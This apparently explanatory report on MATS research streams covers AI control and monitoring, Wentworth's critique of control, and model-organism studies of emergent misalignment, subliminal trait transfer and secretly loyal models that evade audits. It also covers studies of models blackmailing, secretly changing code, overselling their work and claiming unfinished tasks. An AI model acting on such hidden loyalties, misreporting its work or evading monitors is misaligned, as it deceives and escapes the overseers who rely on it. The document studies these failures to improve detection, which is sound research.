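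A fellow who already has a project might prefer to work with Jacob Merizian, another UK AISI researcher. Merizian can suggest ideas or help guide existing work on control or evaluations, according to MATS's *Jacob Merizian*.

These streams are more directed than much of MATS, probably in part because test settings take a long time to build. Fellows who share a setting, or take over one from an earlier cohort, can start experiments sooner than a fellow who arrives with an unrelated question. But they get less practice choosing research questions, a skill they will need if they want to lead research later.

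### From fellow to mentor

Aryan Bhatt joined MATS in Winter 2022-23, about a year before Redwood introduced the control agenda, and worked under Beth Barnes on evaluations of AI agents. In the Summer 2024 cohort, Bhatt's team extended control methods to an agent that operates a Linux computer. Bhatt now leads Redwood's research on high-stakes control, according to MATS's *Aryan Bhatt*, and mentors in its MATS stream.

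Asa Cooper Stickland was in the same winter cohort while finishing a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh. According to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, that period led to papers on measuring situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and on the "reversal curse," in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A." After a research post at New York University, he joined UK AISI and became a mentor himself.

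Hobbhahn was also in that cohort and published work on mechanistic interpretability. Three of the four organizations in the table therefore have a mentor from the same group of 58 fellows, and none of those mentors studied control there. A new agenda has no trained specialists, so its first researchers have to come from neighboring subjects, and experience with AI agents or deceptive behavior was evidently close enough to control.

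Cody Rushing started later, when fellows could learn control from the people who had introduced it. Rushing was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin and did control research in the Summer 2024 cohort under Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. According to MATS's *Cody Rushing*, the work continued into the autumn. By December 2025 Rushing was on Redwood's staff and was a mentor in its stream. Four of the stream's 11 mentors had attended MATS, the other three being Bhatt, Tyler Tracy and Vivek Hebbar.

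Redwood also tells people who want a fellowship to apply to MATS or Astra, which helps sustain this cycle of fellows, recruits and mentors.

How quickly this could enlarge a field depends on how many fellows become mentors. Suppose an agenda starts with two mentors, each mentor takes three fellows a year, and one fellow in three becomes a mentor two years later. If nobody leaves, the agenda has four mentors after two years and ten after four, and its annual intake rises from six fellows to 30. If one fellow in ten becomes a mentor, the number of mentors only doubles in four years. The proportion for control is unknown. MATS's profiles cover people who stayed in the field, so they show that the route exists but not how often fellows complete it.

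This kind of growth also spreads the founders' assumptions. Fellows choose a stream partly because they agree with it, mentors choose fellows who understand its aims, and the most successful fellows select the next cohort. If control research addresses the wrong problem, this process would train more people to work on that problem.

### John Wentworth's case against control

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that control addresses a relatively small part of the risk that AI poses to human survival. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, grants that a scheming model might succeed, and considers estimates of 2% to 20% sensible for early advanced AI. He objects that most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

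One hope behind control research is that companies can use early advanced AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Wentworth thinks the AI will more likely produce "slop," work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test a proposed solution, so a company's researchers may accept a bad one and build the more powerful system believing they have solved the problem. This could happen without any model scheming, and a test showing that the early AI was honest would not reveal the mistake.

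He adds that control methods are unlikely to work on superintelligence, and that control researchers mostly agree. Empirical results can stop applying after much smaller changes than that. For example, if an AI's written reasoning grew to resemble the records of an entire society, people could read only a small fraction of it, and summarizing it accurately would itself be a research problem.

Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but was not persuaded that control should get less than about 20% of the effort in safety research. He disputed that scheming by early AI matters little. He thought it was clearly valuable to prevent such a model from escaping or massively sabotaging research, though he acknowledged that he had not justified a numerical estimate. He also thought control would probably reduce the risk from later, "moderately superintelligent" models.

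Tracy objected to treating early and late dangers as separate, because an early failure of control makes the later problem harder. A model that escaped could help a hostile group start a race to superintelligence, and one running unmonitored inside a company could improve itself unnoticed. A model could also sabotage an experiment that later safety work depended on. Tracy conceded that control looks less promising if people ask AI to invent whole research agendas instead of helping with their own.

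Another defender of control rejected the premise that early AI has to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence directly. It might be enough to build AI systems that are trustworthy and somewhat better than people at safety research, then hand them the remaining work. This would be easier, but people would still have to judge whether to trust those systems, and Wentworth expects them to get that kind of judgment wrong.

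Shlegeris agreed that getting useful research out of AI is a problem, and said the field had mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes because that was technically simpler. But he counted the problem as control only when the model is scheming. His definition therefore excludes Wentworth's central case, an AI that does bad work without meaning to.

One reader made up numbers for the two dangers: a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, which leaves a 0.9% chance of avoiding both. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the first risk to 5%, raising the overall chance to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment instead would cut the second risk to 98%, raising the overall chance to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both deserve billions, but in this example the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, which is close to Wentworth's point.

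The result depends heavily on the 99% figure for the later risk. If that risk were 20%, and the same money again doubled the odds of avoiding it, control would raise the overall chance from 72% to 76% and alignment would raise it to 80%. Alignment's advantage would shrink from a factor of 18 to a factor of two. People who are less pessimistic than Wentworth about superintelligence therefore have more reason to support control, even if they accept the structure of his argument.

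About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two sides had identified their disagreement but not debated it. He expected scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

Some evidence has since come from Redwood Research's own chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he described how AI models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished tasks they had not. This behavior was worst on work that is difficult to check, and AI reviewers sometimes missed it. His account draws mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave a 70% chance that such behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on work where even experts often disagree about what good work looks like.

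That is much closer to Wentworth's slop than to deliberate sabotage, and Greenblatt did not think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal. But he argued that rewarding models in training for appearing to succeed could eventually produce schemers. If that is right, slop and scheming share a cause, and the absence of scheming today is weaker evidence for Wentworth's view that scheming will remain a minor problem.

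Control researchers have started to give these failures more attention. At ControlConf, Redwood's Alex Mallen spoke about controlling models that do not scheme but whose main goal is to score well on the current task. Such models can do sloppy work when it is hard to check. Bhatt warned that many current techniques could become obsolete if companies can no longer monitor models' written reasoning. In *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against scheming models that deliberately do poor work on hard-to-grade research tasks.

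Fellows who share Wentworth's worry can therefore find relevant projects in control, particularly in diffuse control. Scalable oversight is a closer fit for those who want to work on honest mistakes that nobody can detect, because it does not assume that the AI is hostile.

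## What do fellows do in a model-organism project?

Fellows train a specific flaw into an ordinary language model, then check that the flaw is present and that little else has changed. They then experiment on the model to learn how such a flaw could arise, or whether some method would detect it. For example, one aim of the Anthropic stream at MATS is to build deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training while keeping other goals, and to learn which aspects of training make this more likely.

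### From a flaw to an experiment

A fellow first needs a flaw that is easy to define and count. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), a LASR Labs study, describes each flaw as a trigger and a reaction. One of its models has the harmless habit of bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that naturally arising misbehavior is harder to study, partly because researchers struggle to rule out other influences.

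Fellows usually create the flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. The data might be conversations in which an assistant shows the flaw, invented news articles written as if a false belief were true, or pairs of answers in which the flawed one is ranked higher. Another language model often writes this material.

Many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the altered matrix is

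W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a matrix with r columns, and A is a matrix with r rows. The rank r limits how complicated the change can be. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 10,000.

The fellow then measures how often the reaction appears with and without the trigger. Szablewski and colleagues' models showed the reaction in an average of 0.14% of answers to prompts without the trigger, and never in more than 1%.

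A model organism also needs checking for changes beyond the intended flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that expressed the same false beliefs about baking cakes equally often, about 71% of the time. One chatted normally about other subjects, but the other kept repeating itself. They recommend testing general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation, and whether the model's reasoning and internal activity still resemble the original model's. All 11 earlier studies they reviewed reported how often the flaw appeared, but only four fully reported general knowledge and none fully reported conversation quality.

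Any fine-tuning can change a model in unexpected ways, so a careful fellow also trains control models on similar but harmless data. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Afterwards, 5.88% of its coherent answers to test questions counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.52% after training on scatological writing. A model trained on harmful data has to show a clearly higher rate than such controls before a fellow can attribute its misalignment to the harm in the data.

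### Why the work suits a few months and a modest budget

The training itself takes little computing time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained an open model with 3 billion parameters to give harmful medical advice in 397 updates of 16 examples each. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). If the examples averaged 300 tokens, the run needed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take roughly three minutes on a chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ a second, or half an hour at a tenth of that speed.

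Most of the cost therefore probably comes from training many variants, generating thousands of answers and having another model grade them. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each, then 96 more of that size on the outputs of flawed ones. The compute budget for technical fellows at MATS covers many experiments on this scale.

Fellows also find out quickly whether an idea works. The Anthropic stream gives them a week to try out projects, which is long enough to train a first version and see whether the flaw appears. According to MATS, the stream is looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly."

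The cost is low only if fellows use small models with public weights. Fellows outside a company usually can't retrain its best models freely, so they may not learn whether their results hold for the systems that matter most.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident after training models to write insecure code. At MATS, Turner, Soligo and colleagues then built a set of controlled examples for other researchers to study and described them in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

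*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes five training datasets: insecure code, number sequences from a model told to be malicious, bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. The medical dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so researchers can train a control model on the same questions. The flaw needs very little training capacity, since a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to produce it.

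To measure the effect, researchers ask the model eight innocent questions, 50 times each. Another language model grades every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense. Misaligned answers may recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world, although none of the medical or financial data is about either.

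Haseeb and Tahir rebuilt three of these models on a smaller scale. They used 168 prompts outside the training subjects, collected eight answers to each, and set a stricter coherence threshold of 70. Between 27% and 35% of answers were misaligned. A control model trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned answers out of 112, though its prompts were different.

They then searched the models for attention heads that seemed to contribute to the misalignment. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In a test on nine prompts, they replaced the output of five heads in each model with what the original, unflawed model would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads.

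| Training data | Misaligned answers, 168 prompts | Nine prompts, no change | Nine prompts, chosen heads replaced | Nine prompts, random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, so different kinds of bad advice seem to work partly through the same components. The evidence is strong for the finance and sports models, but in the medical model the chosen heads did only about 11 percentage points better than random ones.

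The table also shows how much the misalignment rate depends on the questions. The same medical model gave misaligned answers 27% of the time on one set of prompts and 39% on another. In a test with eight questions, a single question that always drew a misaligned answer would add 12.5 percentage points to the rate. Grading also affects the rate, which ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cutoffs. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

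Even so, the basic effect is well established. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which incorrect advice on several subjects made models broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), members of the original team have since argued that it is easier to make a model misaligned in general than at one task. That would help explain why narrow data has such broad effects.

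Some of the more detailed claims have not replicated as well. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the model changed abruptly from aligned to misaligned during training. Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the internal signs of an abrupt change did not consistently match the model's behavior.

They also made a mistake of their own when they trained a misaligned model on good financial advice. The model recovered after only 40 examples and then seemed immune to further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared. A fellow who didn't check for this could easily have published a promising but false result about how to repair models.

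### Subliminal learning

Fellows in the Anthropic program studied whether a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student developed a preference for owls too. Anthropic reports that misalignment can spread in the same way and that careful filtering does not prevent it.

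For comparison, a second student trains on numbers generated by a version of the teacher without the trait. Both students start from the same model, do the same amount of training on the same kind of data, and answer the same neutral questions. If only the first student prefers owls, the preference must have come from something in its teacher's numbers.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, give a detailed account of the method. The original work tested animal preferences and misalignment, used numbers, computer code and written reasoning as the training data, and covered several model families. Its number experiments discarded between 23% and 38% of the sequences for incorrect formatting, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

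Its main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but nobody can repeat those exactly because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for that model. Van der Weijden and colleagues therefore repeated the animal experiment on open models. They instructed each teacher model to love a particular animal and had it produce 30,000 sequences, of which they kept 10,000 after filtering. They then trained student models with five random seeds.

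The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was sometimes very large for new traits. A student whose teacher had been told to favor Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control sequences, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

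However, the effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. It was also usually weaker in students trained on chess moves instead of numbers. The Qwen student became less likely to name the animal its teacher favored when that animal was a dog, elephant or tiger.

The Qwen students also failed the test of being otherwise normal. After training on numbers from an animal-loving teacher, they named a single favorite animal, as asked, in only about half of their answers, down from about 99%. The control students stayed at about 99%, so ordinary fine-tuning on numbers did not cause the drop.

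Anthropic says that subliminal learning occurs only if the teacher and student share the same base model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions a 2026 study in which text in ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA, because some have found it only with low-rank training.

### Secret loyalties

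A secretly loyal model serves a person or organization that researchers call its "principal". In their position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues give a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. The 2026 MATS stream on secret loyalties aims to understand how such models behave and to develop reliable ways to audit them before the threat becomes catastrophic.

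The stream builds on existing model organisms. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes model organisms made from three sizes of Qwen2.5. They encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already seems to hold extreme views favoring that politician. Otherwise they act as normal assistants. Fabien Roger works at Anthropic and mentors in its MATS stream.

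The training data consisted of 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the assistant acted on the loyalty, and in others it refused because the user did not hold the relevant views or a different politician would benefit. To see whether the refusals mattered, Lamerton and Roger trained another model without them.

| Model | Acts on the loyalty under the right conditions | Behaves normally when the user lacks the relevant views | Behaves normally for other politicians |
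|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no refusals in training | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The refusals made the loyalty much more specific. Without them, the model also tended to favor politicians similar to the intended one, so it seems to have learned a loyalty to a political group. Lamerton and Roger checked the automated grader against their own labels for 50 conversations. Its labels matched theirs in 45, and the other five were false positives.

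They then had auditors look for the loyalty using only the models' outputs. Five standard methods found nothing unless the auditor already knew who the principal was, and even then the best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked better. A language model that read samples of the data could pick out suspicious conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the total, although its precision fell as they became rarer.

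One result shows why untrained control models are useful. An automated auditor that knew both the principal and the activating conditions got loyal-looking behavior from the smallest model in 40% of audits, and from the untrained version of the same model in 70%. The auditor's questions were evidently producing much of the behavior, which could have been mistaken for successful detection without the control.

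These loyalties are narrow, in that the model helps one principal in a restricted set of circumstances. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also describes broader kinds, in which the model decides when and how to help its principal. Building examples across this range is the first of the agenda's five research directions, and much of that work is still open to MATS fellows.

### Is agentic misalignment a model organism?

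Anthropic also counts its fellows' agentic misalignment study, which examined blackmail by models in simulated companies, as model-organism research. In 2026 Anthropic published an update, again partly the work of a fellow, with four more kinds of failure that nobody had trained into the models: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching whistleblowers.

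Anthropic can include this work because it defines model organisms broadly, as controlled demonstrations of potential misalignment. That definition requires researchers to control only the situation, while the narrower one requires them to have put the flaw in the model. Prompted models, which are told how to behave instead of being trained, fall somewhere in between. The ones Szablewski and colleagues made were less precise than the trained ones, showing the flaw in up to 12.5% of answers where it did not belong.

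The broader definition blurs a useful distinction. If a detector fails to flag a model with a planted flaw, the researcher knows that the detector missed something, but if the model instead resorted to blackmail in a simulation, the detector may have missed a harmful goal or the model may simply have followed the cues in the story. The agentic misalignment work makes more sense as a propensity evaluation. It tests the models companies actually sell, so it provides evidence about them that a deliberately damaged model can't.

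### "Lessons from a Chimp"

In July 2025, twelve researchers at UK AISI argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) that research on scheming was repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had celebrated impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

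Summerfield and colleagues criticized scheming research for relying on anecdotes and unclear theories, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating its findings. One of their examples is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told the worker it was blind. People retelling the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

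They were particularly critical of the blackmail study. Its scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in practice. They also suggested a simple control for studies that give a model conflicting instructions. Researchers could tell the model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If it wavers there too, its wavering over whether to shut down may come from confusing instructions rather than self-preservation.

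Summerfield and colleagues discussed some of the possible replies. One is that a single case is enough to show that a dangerous behavior can happen. They answered that researchers still need to reproduce the behavior to tell a real tendency from an accident. Another is that models change so fast that waiting for every experimental control would make results useless. They acknowledged the trade-off but thought the field had gone too far toward speed.

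A third reply is that society can't wait for conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk. Gupta and colleagues, who make a similar criticism of the field, agree that preliminary findings can justify precautions such as monitoring and incident reporting, but argue that researchers should still describe those findings as preliminary. This seems right, since a government can act on evidence that researchers openly describe as weak.

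The criticism applies very unevenly to the work in this section. It applies least to the subliminal learning study, which has a closely matched control and measures a simple outcome, and whose main result an independent team has reproduced. It also applies relatively weakly to the secret-loyalty study, which includes untrained models for comparison, hand-checked results and stated margins of error, but tests only one kind of loyalty in one family of models.

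The emergent misalignment work mostly withstands the criticism too. Summerfield and colleagues praised the original insecure-code study for carefully testing when the behavior spreads, and the MATS team extended that approach to new datasets and models. Its measurements are weaker, because many of the published rates depend on a few questions and an automated judge. The agentic misalignment work withstands the criticism least well. The 2026 update covers more kinds of failure, but they also come from constructed scenarios, so it doesn't establish how models behave outside them.

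### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural one?

Even with good controls, a flaw planted by fine-tuning may not resemble one that develops during a company's normal training. If it doesn't, a detection method could work on model organisms but miss flaws that develop in normal training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), a MATS project, provides strong evidence for this concern. The researchers examined 33 model organisms, including six from Turner, Soligo and colleagues and a cat-loving model from the subliminal learning study. They compared each one's internal activity with that of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general nature of the flaw in 91% of the models,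 compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models but had ten times as many exchanges.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Narrow training therefore seems to make flaws unrealistically easy to find for anyone who can look inside the model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Even one unrelated example for every ten on the target subject reduced the traces considerably.

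Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can make a model's flaw less artificial, but it can also remove the flaw. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six emergent misalignment models whose training data was half ordinary chat. Five showed almost no misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. A fellow may have to choose between a strong flaw that is artificially obvious and a more realistic one that barely appears.

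The way the fellow trains the flaw into the model also affects how easy it is to detect. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models so that each showed a given flaw about equally often, and still found large differences in how easily four methods could detect it. Blending the flaw into a model's regular training often made it harder to find, and training a fresh model on a flawed one's answers made it much harder.

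Artificial training can also make a method look less effective than it is. Wang and colleagues found that one method of reading a model's internal activity worked worse on organisms that had lost more of their general ability, so a method that fails on a damaged model might still work on a healthy one. To limit the damage, they suggest taking a weighted average of the flawed model's weights and the original's, which keeps much of the flaw while restoring more normal behavior.

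The objection is weaker against the two 2025 studies than against most model organisms, at least as studies of causes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on one subject, but not to misbehave on others. In the subliminal learning study, the student models trained only on filtered data that did not mention the trait. In both cases the researchers created conditions that favored the result without directly teaching it. Both studies therefore rank a step higher on the 2023 scale of realism than a model with a directly trained flaw, though real training data is rarely so concentrated.

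The best test of a detection method would be a flaw that nobody planted. Kwon and colleagues mention a possible case, in which a deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Fellows in another MATS stream, on the "Science of Scheming," look for ways training could turn future models into schemers and study whether this becomes easier as models grow more capable. If fellows can produce a schemer without training it to scheme, they will have a much more realistic model for testing detection methods.

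## What skills do these streams select for, and which do they teach?

Interpretability streams at MATS favor applicants who are strong in mathematics, and control streams seem to favor software engineers. Evaluation streams select applicants largely on criteria that MATS's scores don't cover. There is less evidence about what fellows learn. They practice building evaluations, training models and attacking safeguards, but no one seems to have published tests of the same fellows' skills before and after a program.

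It is easy to credit the training with skills that fellows already had. MATS acknowledged in 2024 that people usually need years to develop the skills the field requires, but its main program lasted ten weeks. It found that choosing applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch.

### How MATS scored its applicants

In May 2026, MATS (2026) analyzed how it had chosen fellows for five cohorts. The unsigned analysis is most detailed on Summer 2026. A language model graded applicants' materials, and those with the highest total scores on the empirical track went on to apply to particular streams. The total came from two formulas:

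Total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Machine-learning engineering made up 17.5% of an applicant's total score at MATS, software engineering 10.5% and mathematics 7%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. Someone from a distant field with a research score of 4 got credit for 2.4, which lowered their total by 0.8. They would have needed more than 11 extra points in mathematics to make up for it.

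MATS chose these weights by judgment. It then checked them against the choices of mentors, who reviewed the remaining applicants and ranked the ones they wanted.

### What each group of streams looked for

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* used logistic regression to compare groups of streams. For each group, the regression estimated how an applicant's chance of being ranked by at least one stream changed with all five scores in the formulas together.

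Each coefficient describes the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on one measurement while the others stay the same. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. For mathematics in interpretability, the coefficient is 1.16, so the odds change by a factor of about 3.2.

| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
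|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 (odds × 2.2) | +0.10 (× 1.1) | +0.25 (× 1.3) |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 (× 1.3) | +0.31 (× 1.4) | +0.23 (× 1.3) |
| Software engineering | +0.09 (× 1.1) | +0.14 (× 1.2) | +0.49 (× 1.6) |
| Mathematics | +1.16 (× 3.2) | −0.11 (× 0.90) | +0.15 (× 1.2) |
| Soft skills | +0.21 (× 1.2) | −0.43 (× 0.65) | +0.46 (× 1.6) |
| Applicants in the regression | 325 | 335 | 325 |
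| Ranked applicants in the whole pool | 41 | 60 | 59 |

Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of making a mentor's list. Scoring one standard deviation higher in mathematics would raise that chance to about 26% in interpretability. The same improvement in software engineering would raise it to about 15% in control. In capability evaluations, a soft-skills score one standard deviation higher would go with a lower chance, about 7%.

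The analysis contradicts itself on whether mathematics helps applicants to control streams. According to its written conclusions, mathematics counts strongly against applicants to control and oversight streams, but the coefficient in its table is +0.15, a slight advantage. Its overall summary mentions only software engineering and soft skills for these streams, which fits the table. Without the underlying data, it is unclear whether mathematics helps or hurts.

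MATS did not publish margins of error for these coefficients, and the samples contain few ranked applicants. The whole pools contain 41, 60 and 59, but the regressions cover only people with all five scores, about half of each pool. If mentors ranked those people at the same rate as everyone else, the three regressions contain about 22, 29 and 31 ranked applicants. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten for every measurement, or 50 for five scores.

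A rough calculation from those numbers gives plausible ranges of 2.1 to 4.9 for the mathematics factor in interpretability, about 1.1 to 2.4 for software engineering in control, and 0.44 to 0.95 for soft skills in evaluations. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they ignore overlap between the scores. The mathematics result is still fairly secure, but the other two could easily be chance, especially since the table has 15 coefficients.

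The soft-skills result for evaluations is the easiest to misread. MATS warns that a negative coefficient is often a side effect of overlapping scores, and suggests that "soft skills" may mean different things in different streams. The central score may also have created part of the pattern, because everyone in the sample had already passed it, and those with weak technical scores probably had other strengths. Evaluation mentors are also unlikely to dislike these skills, given what they ask for. For the stream run by Megan Kinniment of METR, MATS asks for people who know when to seek help and can write code that other researchers can build on.

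The five scores also predict the choices of evaluation mentors rather poorly. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, the regression rates the ranked one higher 84% of the time in interpretability, 75% in control and 67% in evaluations, compared with 50% for guessing. One likely reason is that the evaluation group includes streams on biology, cyberattacks and autonomous agents. A virologist could be the best candidate for a biology stream and useless to a cyberattack stream, and none of the five scores measures knowledge of virology.

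There are no comparable figures for model organisms. The best evidence is what mentors ask for, such as the ability to run many experiments quickly.

### How stable are these preferences?

A second regression, in MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, pooled 480 empirical applicants, 65 of whom mentors had ranked. It gave research skills 57% of the weight, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15% and soft skills 5%. Machine-learning engineering got no weight because its coefficient was negative, though it was positive for all three groups in the separate regressions. Both results can be correct, since the pooled sample covers a different set of people and streams, but the coefficient's sign changes too easily to be a good basis for career advice.

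The new weights improved the predictions only slightly. They put the ranked applicant ahead 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the original weights, and the margins of error overlap. MATS concluded that its weights were reasonable, if not ideal.

Mentors differ even within a group. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the order in which each stream ranked its applicants with the order of their central scores. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. In control, the correlation was 0.43 for Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, 0.26 for Alan Cooney of UK AISI and 0.16 for Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Across all 25 streams, it ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Most streams ranked between 5 and 13 people, so much of this variation could be noise. Even so, an applicant is probably better off reading a stream's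 description closely than trying to match the average profile for its subject.

### A test of research taste

Many empirical streams also asked applicants to take a test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants assessed an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports the results for 393 people.

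| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test predicted rankings about as well as the central score did, although the two had a correlation of only 0.03. It therefore seems to measure something that the rest of the application misses. But mentors who requested the test presumably looked at the results, so it may have predicted their rankings only because they trusted it. Someone would have to compare test scores with fellows' later research to find out whether the test measures taste.

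The flagged applicants averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so the score alone could not distinguish them from the best candidates. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* also reports that scores on the test's two halves overlapped considerably, with a correlation of 0.64, and suggests shortening the test to one half.

### Does selection pick the people who do well?

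Applicants to three earlier MATS cohorts took a programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that their scores predicted who got in but not how highly their mentors later rated them.

| Cohort | How often the admitted applicant had the higher score (95% confidence interval) | Correlation with overall mentor rating | Correlation with rating for mission alignment |
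|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 71% (63–78%) | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| Summer 2025 | 70% (63–76%) | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Winter 2025-26 | 78% (74–82%) | +0.02 | −0.14 |

Programming ability may still matter. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and someone admitted despite a poor coding score probably had other strengths, such as a good publication record. Those strengths would make the test look less useful than it is. Each correlation also comes from only 57 to 71 fellows, so the true figure could be 0.2 higher or lower. Still, the result gives MATS little reason to rely on the test, and the analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

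The last column, which may have the same explanation, shows that fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for mission alignment (commitment to the program's goals) in all three cohorts. Programmers may care less about AI risk than other applicants do. Or MATS may have accepted weaker programmers only when they were unusually committed, which would produce the same pattern even if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants.

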